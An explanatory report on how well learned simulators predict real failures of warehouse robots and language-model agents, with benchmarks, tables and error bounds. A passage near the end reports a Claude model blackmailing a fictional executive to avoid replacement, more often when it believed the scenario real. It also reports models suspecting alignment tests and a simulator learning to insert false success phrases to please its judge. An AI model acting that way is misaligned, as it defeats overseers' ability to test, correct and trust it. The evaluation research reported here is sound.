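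Suppose $T$ is 100 and the simulator gives the warehouse robot 0.1 points too little at every step. Every policy then scores ten points too low, and the ranking is correct. But suppose the new policy stays close to the inside shelf, where the simulator gives 0.1 points too much. The old policy still scores ten points too low, but the new one scores ten points too high, so the new policy could be 19 points worse in reality and still score higher in simulation.

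The errors in the two policies' scores therefore mostly cancel if the simulator makes the same mistakes for both and the policies encounter similar situations. Suppose the simulator's error in any given situation is the same for both policies and varies by at most 0.2 points between situations. If the total variation distance between the distributions of situations they encounter is 0.1, the predicted gap between their scores is wrong by at most $100\times0.2\times0.1=2$ points, even if both scores are wrong by far more.

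### Forty-five policies at 500 steps

Ariq and Ahmad tested this on two standard tasks, making a simulated robot run and making one walk. A physics engine stood in for the real environment. For each task, they trained policies with three algorithms, three times each, and saved five versions from every training run, which gave them 45 policies per task. They then fitted an ensemble of five learned simulators to 500,000 recorded transitions. They ran each policy 128 times for 500 steps in the learned simulator and 50 times in the physics engine.

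Kendall's $\tau$, the share of policy pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, was 0.962 for the runner and 0.800 for the walker, so about 98% and 90% of pairs were in the right order. The scores themselves could be far off. The best walking policy scored 171 in the physics engine, while no policy scored above 137 in the learned simulator.

Similar policies didn't always have similar errors. Among walking policies, the simulator reversed the order of 4.4% of pairs from the same training run and 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. Among running policies, errors cancelled slightly less well within a training run than between runs.

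Ariq and Ahmad had also hoped that shared errors would make real testing cheaper. Engineers could run two policies from the same starting conditions, in reality and in simulation, and use the results to correct the simulated gap. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the simulator's errors for the two policies in one such test, then

$$\text{Var}(D_1-D_2)=\text{Var}(D_1)+\text{Var}(D_2)-2\,\text{Cov}(D_1,D_2).$$

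With equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, matching the starting conditions would reduce the number of real runs needed to a tenth. The measured correlations averaged 0.007 for the runner and 0.090 for the walker. Matching reduced the standard deviation by 2.5% on one task and increased it by 1.9% on the other, so it was almost useless. The two policies start under the same conditions but soon reach different states, where the simulator makes different mistakes. The ranking could still be good because it depends on each policy's average error, which can be similar even if the errors in individual runs are unrelated.

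Ariq and Ahmad also built a selection method that used real runs to correct the simulator's ranking and required statistical proof before eliminating a policy. With 64 real runs, it could prove which policy was best in only 13.2% of trials on the running task and none on the walking task. When it had to choose without proof, it chose better walking policies than a method that used only real runs with 16 or 32 real runs, but worse ones with 64.

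Finally, they took ten policies for each task and trained them further inside the unchanged simulator. Average real returns fell by 22 points for the runner and 28.5 for the walker, while simulated returns fell by only 4.6 and 17.5. One running policy's real return dropped from 329 to 150 while its simulated return stayed at about 372. This is just as dangerous as the usual pattern of exploitation, where the simulated score rises as the real one falls, because the simulated score gives little sign of the loss. Checks against two or four sets of real runs detected none of the harmful changes. Checks against eight sets detected two thirds of the harmful changes for the runner and none for the walker.

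### How robots fail, and at which stage

To fix a policy, engineers need to know what went wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learned simulators can provide this information by comparing seven of them with reference runs that started from the same image, robot position and instruction. Most reference runs took place in two physics simulators: RoboTwin, with 20 tasks for a two-armed robot, and LIBERO, with ten for a single arm. The team also tested a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, on sweeping up trash and collecting clothes.

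On RoboTwin, five policies made 50 reference runs for each task. Two experts sorted the failures into planning failures, such as trying to put soap in a drawer before opening it, and execution failures, such as dropping a bottle. They also recorded the stage at which each run went decisively wrong. The team then repeated the reference runs to measure how much the results varied by chance.

The frequencies of the two failure types were off by an average of 15.9 percentage points in the best simulator and 33.5 in the worst. Repeated reference runs differed by 6.1 points. If a policy made planning errors in 10% of runs and execution errors in 30%, a simulator with an error of 20 points might show 30% and 10% instead. Its overall success rate would be right, but engineers would work on the wrong part of the policy.

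The table shows how well each simulator reproduced the differences between the five policies. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

| Simulator | Success rate | Planning failures | Execution failures | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reference runs | 0.942 | 0.796 | 0.831 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.456 | 0.348 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | 0.336 | 0.142 | −0.004 |
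| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | 0.353 | −0.086 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | −0.121 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | 0.008 | 0.038 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | 0.102 | −0.306 | −0.123 |

No simulator reproduced which policies tend to fail at which stage. DW05, the best at comparing success rates, was little better than chance at this. Repeated reference runs agreed closely, so the stage of failure is a stable property of these policies, and random variation doesn't explain the poor results.

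In one task, the robot had to arrange three blocks by size. One policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing a block in 16%, but DreamDojo predicted 6% for grasping and 46% for placing. For all five policies, the most common failure was grasping in the reference runs and placing in DreamDojo, so an engineer relying on DreamDojo would have tried to improve the wrong movement.

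Even the correlations for success are far below the roughly 0.98 that Jeon and colleagues and Runway report. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues calculated correlations within each task and then averaged them, whereas an overall score for each policy lets errors on different tasks cancel out. Three of the five policies were also versions of the same model trained on different amounts of data, which may have made them harder to tell apart than the policies on a public leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues themselves adapted all the simulators to the tasks, using expert demonstrations that probably contained few failures to learn from. A simulator's own developers might have got better results with more varied data.

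For the real humanoid, the simulated frequencies of failure types were off by 9 to 24 percentage points. A2World reproduced differences between policies fairly well for sweeping, with correlations of 0.51 for failure types and 0.47 for stages, but for collecting clothes the correlations fell to −0.21 and 0.05. These figures rest on only four versions of the policy per task, and the team didn't repeat the real runs to measure chance variation. They are a reason to check a simulator separately on each task, but are too uncertain to rank simulators.

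### A bottle turned by 20 degrees

Engineers also want to know how much a scene can change before a policy starts to fail. Zhang and colleagues moved, rotated or resized one object in small steps and ran a policy ten times at each setting. They chose 60 pairs of neighbouring settings on RoboTwin where the success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. Some of those differences might have been due to chance, so they measured them again with fresh reference runs before testing the learned simulators.

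In one pair, a policy had to adjust the position of a bottle. It succeeded in every reference run when the bottle was rotated by −60 degrees and in none at −80 degrees. Four of the seven simulators predicted that the extra rotation would improve the policy's success rate, and one predicted no change. The other two, A2World and GE-Sim, correctly predicted a decline, but of only 20 percentage points.

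Over all 60 pairs, the seven simulators understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. This is partly due to how the team chose the pairs, because almost any mistake will make a very large change look smaller. The comparisons aren't independent either, because every simulator was tested on the same pairs. But the simulators also often got the direction of the change wrong. The highest accuracy was 68.5% for changes in position, 59.0% for rotations and 75.8% for changes in size, each from a different simulator or pair of simulators. Repeated reference runs agreed on the direction at least 95% of the time.

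This matters more for safety than an error in the average success rate. The warehouse company might simulate the new policy with the load centred and then 4 cm off centre, and find that the robot clips shelves about equally often in both cases. If the simulator is as insensitive as these seven, the real robot might be safe in the first case and hit the shelf every time in the second.

### Too optimistic or too pessimistic?

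*MiraBench* used more than 16,000 human judgements to test 12 model configurations and found that the over-optimism described earlier was widespread. Larger models weren't reliably better at following the robot's actions, so making simulators larger may not fix the problem.

Simulators can also be too pessimistic. In one LIBERO task, the robot had to put a can of soup and a carton of tomato sauce in a basket. Three policies failed to grasp the soup in 18%, 36% and 26% of reference runs, while DreamDojo showed them failing in 98% to 100%. In another task, rotating a book from 40 to 50 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100% to 70%, but three simulators predicted 0% at both angles, so they also missed the effect of the rotation.

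The two findings are compatible. A simulator that wrongly shows some grasps succeeding can also lose track of an object in the gripper, and a long task gives it many chances to do so. If a simulator wrongly makes 10% of attempts fail at each of six stages, a perfect policy will complete only 53% of its simulated runs. Which error dominates probably depends on task length and the simulator's training data, so engineers can't correct the simulator's results by assuming that real robots always do worse than simulated ones.

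### What happens in longer runs

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how image quality changes over 40-second simulated runs, divided into 40 chunks of ten frames. The table gives peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better.

| Simulator | 0–8 s | 8–16 s | 32–40 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 14.1 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 12.8 |
| Wan 2.1 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
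| Wan 2.1 with added memory | 19.8 | 17.0 | 17.4 |

Most simulators lost most of their accuracy in the first 16 seconds and then changed little. A score of 13 decibels means the typical pixel is wrong by more than a fifth of the full brightness range, so the errors may have levelled off because they could hardly get larger. The memory, which keeps the first image and a summary of earlier ones, helped at every stage. But scores on a second measure, which compares the look and movement of whole clips, still became almost three times worse between the first and last eight seconds.

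Ma and colleagues argue that small errors can eventually change the verdict on a policy. This is plausible, but they report how image quality changes over time, not how often the verdict was right at each run length. Jeon and colleagues designed a training method for long rollouts, partly by training the simulator on its own output, but their correlations are for whole runs. To find a skill horizon for verdicts, a team would have to group paired runs by when the real robot failed and check how far into a run the simulator could still predict the failure.

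Ma and colleagues collected human scores for full simulated runs made from entries to a public competition. Across the entries, visual fidelity had a correlation of 0.78 with these scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems against MiraBench's finding that realistic images were a poor guide to whether a simulator followed the robot's actions. The human scores directly rewarded image quality, since a video with the correct outcome got three points if it looked right and two if it didn't. A badly broken simulator will also tend to get both the images and the outcome wrong, which raises the correlation without helping anyone choose between two good simulators. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with the scores, because a simulator can keep the background perfectly stable by ignoring the robot's actions and showing a still image.

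### When the judge is wrong

The person or model that scores the simulated videos also makes mistakes. Suppose the warehouse robot clips a shelf on 1% of simulated turns. An automatic judge notices 90% of the clips but also reports a clip on 2% of clean turns. The reported failure rate is then

$$0.01\times0.90+0.99\times0.02=2.9\%,$$

almost three times the rate in the videos. For a policy that clips on 3% of turns, the same judge would report 4.6%. The ranking survives, but the failure rates are wrong even if the simulator is perfect.

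Ma and colleagues trained a model to score videos from 0 to 3 and compared its scores with people's on more than 5,000 videos. The scores were identical 87.8% of the time and within one point 99.2% of the time, which they call near-perfect agreement. But a one-point difference can reverse the verdict, because a 2 means that the simulated outcome matched the real one and a 1 means that it didn't. They also found that when a general-purpose model rated physical interactions, such as contact and friction, its scores correlated slightly negatively with people's (−0.11).

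Judges can also miss failures that don't appear in the frames they are given. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, WorldGym's released code gives the judge only frames 0, 20 and 40 of each run. Those may be enough to show whether an object ended up in the right place, but a collision at frame 10 could easily leave no trace in them. WorldGym asks the judge five times about the same frames and takes the majority verdict. This reduces random mistakes but can't reveal a collision that left no trace in those frames.

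Zhang and colleagues labelled their videos more carefully. Two models judged each video, and an expert settled the roughly 10% of cases where they disagreed. In a random sample of reference videos, these labels matched the physics simulator's record of success 99.8% of the time. Generated videos have no such record, so the team took a sample of the labels on which both models agreed and compared it with human judgement, which matched 97% of the time. But the team instructed the judges to ignore how the robot carried out the task, and to count the task as complete even if the robot undid its work afterwards. Those rules are sensible for measuring success, but a safety test needs different ones, because a robot that hit a shelf before delivering its load would pass under these.

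The warehouse company can measure the judge's errors separately from the simulator's. It can test the judge on real videos with known outcomes, then have people score a sample of simulated videos that the judge has already scored. Both checks are necessary because a judge that is reliable on real videos may score a video wrongly when an object melts or vanishes, which sometimes happens in generated videos.

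### Do the results apply to cars?

None of these comparisons involved a vehicle. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* notes that policy evaluation is among the listed uses of GAIA-3, a learned simulator from the British self-driving company Wayve. Waymo's simulated tornadoes and elephants, described earlier, show the range of scenes a driving simulator can generate. But neither the listed use nor the convincing scenes establish that a car would fail in the simulator in the same situations where it fails on the road.

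The robot results may not carry over to cars, which could be easier or harder to simulate. Robot simulators have particular trouble with contact between objects, which a car mostly avoids. But a car's safety depends on how other drivers and pedestrians react to it, which hardly matters for a robot arm working alone at a table. Serious failures are also far rarer on the road. The policies in WorldFailBench failed often enough for 50 runs to show a pattern, while a car that crashes once in a million miles would produce almost no crashes to compare.

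Driving companies could do what weather forecasters do and check more common events first. Their recordings of ordinary drives include many cases of hard braking and near misses. A company could start its simulator a few seconds before each of these events, let the same version of the driving software take over, and count how often the simulated car brakes at the same point as the real one. It would also need to include quiet stretches of road to count false alarms.

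## Can simulated environments foresee the failures of language-model agents?

Tests in which one language model simulates the environment for another have exposed risks, but they also produce failures that wouldn't occur in the real environment and miss some that would. In small text-based worlds, trained simulators can predict ten steps ahead with useful accuracy. Nobody seems to have measured how many turns ahead such a simulator can foresee an agent's failures in everyday software.

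### One model plays the world

Suppose the warehouse company also has a language-model agent that handles returns. It reads customers' messages, looks up orders in a database and issues refunds by calling software tools. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues for letting agents practise on a learned copy of such systems, because an agent on a live account could move money or do something else it can't undo.

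In a simulated test, a second model stands in for the database, the email system and the customer. It reads the conversation so far and a description of the tools, then writes what a tool would return or what the customer would say. The agent responds, and the process repeats.

The simulator's errors in such a test are false facts rather than distances. If the agent cancels an order on turn 3, the simulated database may show it as shipped on turn 12. If the agent mistypes an order number, the simulator may invent a matching order instead of returning an error. The simulator rereads the conversation at every turn, so the invented order can persist. If each turn has a 1% chance of introducing a false fact that is never corrected, about 40% of 50-turn runs will contain at least one, though a false fact changes the test's verdict only if the agent acts on it.

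ToolEmu, released in 2023 by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, pioneered this kind of safety test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, reports that ToolEmu used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools in 144 test cases. This took about 15 minutes, while a real sandbox (an isolated copy of the software) would have taken about eight hours. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time.

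Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found to be real-world risks. A developer looking for faults to fix can tolerate about three false alarms in ten. But the reviewers saw only failures that had appeared in the simulation, so their review couldn't measure how many the simulation had missed.

### Predicting one turn, then ten

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, tested how well language models predict a single response from real software. Its benchmark has 2,170 cases from terminals, websites, phones and other systems. In each case, the model is given the real history up to some turn and predicts the next response, which a judge compares with the real one. A model the team had trained for this task scored highest, averaging 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities scored. Because every prediction starts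 from a real history, the scores don't include the errors that build up when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions.

The team also found that training can make a simulator worse for safety testing. While being trained to get better ratings from a judging model, their simulator began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". A simulated tool that reports success too readily will hide the agent's mistakes. The team countered this partly by adding automatic checks that such phrases couldn't influence.

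*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy step by step. One of its tests uses CEO-Bench, an artificial business whose cash, subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues the models have to predict. For each moment to be predicted, the models start between one and ten steps earlier and receive the recorded actions in between. Scores fall as the lead time grows, and harder targets can't explain the drop because the targets are the same at every lead time.

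| Method | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last known state | 90.1 | 74.6 | 59.2 |
| Time-series forecaster | 83.8 | 72.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 92.7 | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| Trained model, run on its own output | 92.2 | 82.8 | 72.2 |
| Trained model, all steps in one pass | 93.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |

GPT-5.2's lead over the time-series forecaster shrank from 8.9 points to 3.2, so by that standard its skill horizon may lie not far beyond ten steps. The best trained model's lead over the same forecaster grew from 10.0 points to 15.5. GPT-5.2's lead over repeating the last known state also grew, from 2.6 points to 10.3, which might suggest a distant horizon, but that baseline becomes easier to beat as the business changes.

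The one-pass model lists the changes each action causes, and ordinary program code applies them to the stored state, so facts that no action has touched can't get lost in rewriting. On Jericho, a set of text adventure games, this model was more accurate only in longer predictions. A model run on its own output predicted the game score better at one and five steps, but its average error reached 4.7 points at 20 steps, compared with 2.2 for the one-pass model.

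The team also planted a false loss of $5,000 a week in the business's state. The model run on its own output then scored 8 to 14 points lower at every depth from one step to ten, and the drop showed no clear upward trend with depth. The false fact persisted, but its effect didn't multiply as the position error of a toppling stack would. The one-pass model scored only 1.7 points lower on average.

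All these predictions used recorded actions, but a new agent will choose different ones. Wang, Gao and colleagues split the same business histories into branches with different plans, such as rapid growth or cost cutting. Only the one-pass model distinguished the branches better than a forecast that ignored the plan. Two trained models that predicted directly from the raw history did slightly worse than that forecast, although they were reasonably accurate on recorded runs.

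### Success that disappears on replay

A closed-loop test needs a different check. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt each task once in the real environment and once in a simulated one, then replayed the simulated run's actions in the real environment. They used two text games, ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (school science experiments).

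| Simulator | Game | Real success | Simulated success | Success on replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | ALFWorld | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| Trace2Env | ALFWorld | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| Prompted language model | SciWorld | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| Trace2Env | SciWorld | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

The prompted simulator got ALFWorld's overall success rate nearly right, but almost none of the action sequences worked in the real game. In one run, the agent tried to place a tissue box with a "put" command that ALFWorld doesn't accept. The real game would have left the box in the agent's hands, but the simulator reported it as placed, and everything afterwards was consistent with that mistake. Many household chores end with putting something somewhere, so this error could explain much of the failure in the real game. Errors don't have to build up over many turns, because accepting a single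 invalid command can be enough to make a sequence fail.

Replay is a harsh test, since the agent can't react when a command fails. In the real game the agent completed 93% of the tasks, so it evidently did find the right command. The 3% therefore shows that the simulator misrepresented how the agent succeeds, and it doesn't measure the agent's ability.

Trace2Env, the team's own method, builds a reference book from recorded sessions and keeps a separate record of the current state. It checks each change to that record against the rules in the book before accepting it. For ALFWorld, 40 successful sessions were enough to build the book.

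Training on many more recordings also helps. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on 40,000 to 70,000 sessions per environment and tested them with seven agents. They divided the success rate on replay by the real success rate, so a ratio of 1 means the two were equal. For one of their simulators, the ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in a third text game, but only 0.67 in WebShop, an online shop where the simulator has to generate the search results itself. When the team started a run from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

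The simulators were least reliable for weak agents. Most of the training sessions came from GPT-4o, and the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.16 in WebShop. In a smaller SciWorld trial, training on sessions from four different agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, although none of the sessions were its own. This is another example of the action-coverage gap, which is a problem for safety testing because an agent that often fails is also more likely to take actions that are missing from the training sessions.

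A ratio near 1 is limited evidence because it compares two rates, and different tasks might succeed in each. It also shows only whether simulated successes hold up, while a safety tester would want to replay the simulated failures too.

Li, Wang and colleagues directly tested whether a simulator can foresee failure, but only one step ahead. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone. Before buying, the agent used the simulator to predict whether the purchase would succeed, and bought only if the prediction was yes. With up to two checks per task, the seven agents' real success rates rose by 1 to 15.6 percentage points. Allowing 50 checks often helped less than allowing two. As in the Dual-Frontier tool-use experiment, a simulator that is often wrong can still improve decisions if the agent uses it selectively.

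### Customers who are too helpful

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer in τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents that normally uses simulated customers. The people and the models role-played the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, always with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent failed 36.4% of the time with people. It failed less often with most of the general-purpose models, and only 22.2% of the time with the most favourable one.

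Simulated customers were too polite and supplied too much information at once. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1%. A person returning a jacket might only ask for help with a return, whereas a simulated customer may also give a name, email address, order number and date. The agent then doesn't have to find the right order from an incomplete request. This error is fully present in the first message and doesn't necessarily get worse over a longer run.

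Telling the simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made some of the simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6. A separate group of people playing the same customers scored 92.7.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulation underestimated an agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The study used 18 shopping tasks, chosen by how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five simulated runs.

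Some of this gap would appear even with perfect simulated customers. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so the tasks that appear impossible will include some the agent can sometimes complete. But this selection effect doesn't explain everything, because changing only the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks from 67% to 76%.

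The causes of failure also differed. The team examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. Customers' mistakes and misunderstandings usually caused the failures with people. Like the robot simulators that showed failures at the wrong stage, simulated customers could lead engineers to fix the wrong thing. The simulations also hid differences between groups of customers. The agent completed 51% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulations predicted results much less accurately for the second group.

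Whether an agent has failed can itself be disputed. τ-bench marks a conversation as successful if the final database is correct and the agent has given any required information. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, people considered 71% of the conversations marked as failures to be successes, and a third of those marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful.

### Software that really runs

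The company could instead give its agent a working copy of the order system with invented customers. A real database records each cancelled order, so there is no prediction error to compound. Most benchmarks use sandboxes of some kind. Of the 40 that Li, Fung and colleagues surveyed, only ToolEmu relied on a language model to simulate the tools. They found that agents tend to show more unsafe behaviour in more realistic environments than in less realistic ones testing similar risks. This suggests that realism matters, but the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, tools and scoring, so it may not be the whole cause.

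Writing the simulated tools as program code is cheaper. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested this against 14 real tools from the workplace app Lark, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. It reconstructed the situation before each interaction so that the real and simulated tools started from the same state. On two measures of text similarity, the coded tools scored about three times as high as a baseline that often produced generic error messages. Including failures was a good choice because an agent's recovery depends on the exact error it receives.

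Even a test environment that runs real software can leave out the event that causes a failure. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) built a clinic-booking site where an appointment's location changes after the agent has seen it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 attempts when the site gave no further information, and in 2 of 16 when it showed a reminder and a link to the original record. When the confirmation page showed the new location, the model succeeded in 15 of 16. Yet in a similar insurance task, it checked for changes without prompting and succeeded in all 10 attempts. A sandbox where only the agent can change anything would never reveal the booking failure, however many turns it ran.

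An agent may also fail to reach the dangerous part of a test. Li, Fung and colleagues report that WASP, a test of web agents against hidden malicious instructions, attributed much of the agents' apparent safety to "security by incompetence", because they weren't capable enough to complete the attack. A more capable agent might complete it. Running real tools doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) does so, but the language models judging its results sometimes missed cases where an agent carried out an unsafe request without agreeing to it in words.

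### When the agent suspects a test

AI companies also use simulated scenarios to look for misbehaviour before they release a model. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, for example, has one model play the users and tools while another scores the transcripts for deception and other problems. Testers can gauge realism by counting how often the tested model remarks that it may be in a test, but a scenario that convinces the model may still contain tools that behave unlike real ones.

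Many simulated scenarios don't convince the agent that they are real. A late-2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release Claude model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would misbehave. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result, but a 2025 Anthropic experiment provides some evidence that behaviour can differ. In that experiment, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it stated that it was a test. The experimenters didn't assign these beliefs, so something else about the runs may explain part of the difference.

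Suppose the returns agent issues an unauthorised refund in 5% of sessions when it takes the customer to be real, and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of simulated sessions and in no real ones, the simulated rate is

$$0.96\times1\%+0.04\times5\%\approx1.2\%,$$

less than a quarter of the real rate. The simulator could predict every database response perfectly and the result would be the same, because the error is in the agent's choices. It needn't grow with depth, since the agent may become suspicious on reading the first message. A long run can make matters worse if the simulator eventually contradicts itself and gives the test away. Real software removes those contradictions, but an order system with twelve customers and no history before last Tuesday may look just as suspicious.

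## What rollout depth supports a claim that an agent is safe?

Rollout depth hardly matters when a simulated robot clips a shelf, because the company can send the real robot into the same turn to see whether it clips the shelf too. A claim that clips are rare is much harder to support. Suppose the engineers simulate 1,000 turns without a clip and want to conclude that the new policy clips a shelf on fewer than 1% of real turns. Even with a simulator more accurate than anyone could confirm, that conclusion would cover only the first 70 steps of a 200-step turn.

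Limits like this come from two calculations, one about probabilities and one about distances. Both assume that the agent behaves in the simulator as it would in the same real situation, so they don't cover a language model that acts differently when it suspects it is being tested.

### A depth budget for the failure rate

The overlap argument that Lobel and Parr used for returns also limits the error in a simulated failure rate. If the transition error, measured as total variation, is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the real and simulated distributions of runs still share at least $(1-\epsilon)^H$ of their probability after $H$ steps, and the shared runs contain the same failures. The real failure probability $q$ and the simulated one $\hat{q}$ therefore satisfy

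$$|q-\hat{q}| \le 1-(1-\epsilon)^H \le H\epsilon.$$

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves this limit for any property that can be decided from a run of $H$ steps, and shows that the limit is tight.

If the simulated robot clipped a shelf on 0.3% of turns, 1,000 clean turns in a row would happen about one time in twenty. So 1,000 clean turns give a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the simulated failure rate. To claim a real failure rate below 1%, the engineers have 0.7 percentage points left for the simulator's error. At $\epsilon=0.0001$ per step, that allows 70 steps.

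| Transition error $\epsilon$ | Steps allowed after 1,000 clean runs | After 10,000 clean runs | After unlimited clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 70 | 97 | 100 |
| 0.00003 | 234 | 324 | 335 |

Running more simulations soon stops helping because it reduces only the sampling error. To cover the full turn with 1,000 clean runs, the company would need a transition error of about 0.000035. Predicting in one-second chunks instead of tenths of a second reduces the number of predictions from 200 to 20, but this helps only if the simulator predicts a whole second nearly as well as a tenth of one.

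The company could also establish the 1% claim without a simulator. About 300 clean real turns, or 100 minutes of driving, give the same 95% limit. Simulation would be more valuable for a claim of less than one clip in 10,000 turns, which otherwise needs about 30,000 clean real turns, or a week of nonstop driving. But with $\epsilon=0.0001$, a single predicted step uses up the whole allowance for that claim.

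Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, set a similar limit on a learned simulator's error, expressed as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. To estimate to within $d$ the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps, they require a divergence of at most $d^2/(2n^2)$ in every state. For 200 steps and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about one billionth. They call the assumption "quite strong" and say it may hold only after thorough exploration of all the states, although accuracy in the states that matter for safety might be enough.

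### Why nobody can confirm such a small error

The transition error is the largest gap between the simulator's probability and the real one, over all states and all events. Suppose that in one state, the load has a real probability of about 1% of touching the upright in the next step. To measure that probability to within 0.0001, the engineers would have to repeat the step with the real robot almost four million times, and then do the same for every other state the new policy might visit. Ensemble disagreement can't replace these measurements, because it can be many times smaller than the error.

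Showing that a simulator is not accurate enough is easier than showing that it is. Bian and Abate's limit also applies to an observer who sees one run and guesses whether it is real or simulated. With $\epsilon=0.0001$ and 70 steps, even the best possible observer would be right at most 50.35% of the time. If the engineers train a classifier that is right 60% of the time on new runs, the transition error must be at least 0.003, about thirty times too large. The classifier might be reacting to image noise that has nothing to do with clips, so they should also try it on the positions of the robot and load alone. If the classifier can't tell real runs from simulated ones, that is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because a better classifier might succeed.

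For deterministic simulators, which predict a single next state, the bound is usually uninformative. Total variation ignores distance, so it can be 1 even if the prediction is off by only a millimetre. The bound on the difference between the two failure rates is then 100 percentage points, the largest difference possible.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a prediction made with certainty is off by a millimetre, the distance is one millimetre. *SPiDR* (2025) bounds this distance by the spread among several simulated versions of the next step, plus a term for the mismatch that none of the versions captures. Someone still has to know that this mismatch is small, and it might not be if every version treats a wet floor as dry. A small distance also doesn't guarantee a small error in the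 failure rate, because a millimetre can separate a near miss from a collision.

Another option is to measure the gap over whole runs instead of single steps. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) shows how to use a count of simulated failures to bound the real failure probability when the simulated and real probabilities differ by no more than a known amount. This avoids multiplying a small per-step error by the number of steps. But finding that amount for the new policy requires real runs of it.

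### A depth budget for clearance

The engineers can instead ask whether the simulated robot stayed far enough from the shelf to allow for errors in its position. With an error of at most $\epsilon$ millimetres per step and a growth factor of $L$, the growth formula derived earlier limits the total error at step $H$. A simulated run supports a claim of safety if, at every step, its clearance $c$ satisfies

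$$c > \epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

Suppose the error is 1 mm per step, the growth factor is 1.1 and the simulated load's closest approach to the shelf is 100 mm. The budget is then 25 steps. Halving the error per step or doubling the clearance extends it to 31 steps. Lowering the growth factor to 1.05 instead extends it to 36. At a growth factor of 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10 mm, so the budget is unlimited.

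The later the robot passes the shelf, the more clearance it needs: 16 mm at step 10, 98 mm at step 25, and 443 mm at step 40. A run that squeezes past an upright early and then drives down an open aisle may therefore pass, but may fail if the order is reversed.

This budget is easier to apply than the one for probabilities, because engineers can measure position errors in millimetres and it works for deterministic simulators. Its weakness is that it needs a limit on the largest error. An average error of 1 mm is not enough, since a single error of 20 cm breaks the argument. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) replaces the single number with a limit that depends on the state and action and holds with a stated probability. In the warehouse, that limit could be tight in open aisles and loose near contact. It relies on an assumption about how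 sharply the dynamics can change between sampled states, and they change most sharply at contact.

The growth factor also has to describe the robot and its steering together, including when a wheel loses its grip. For requirements that aren't simple distances, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a robustness score that is negative when a run breaks the requirement and otherwise measures how much room was left. The paper's braking car has to avoid the vehicle ahead without stopping too far behind it, so it has a margin on both sides.

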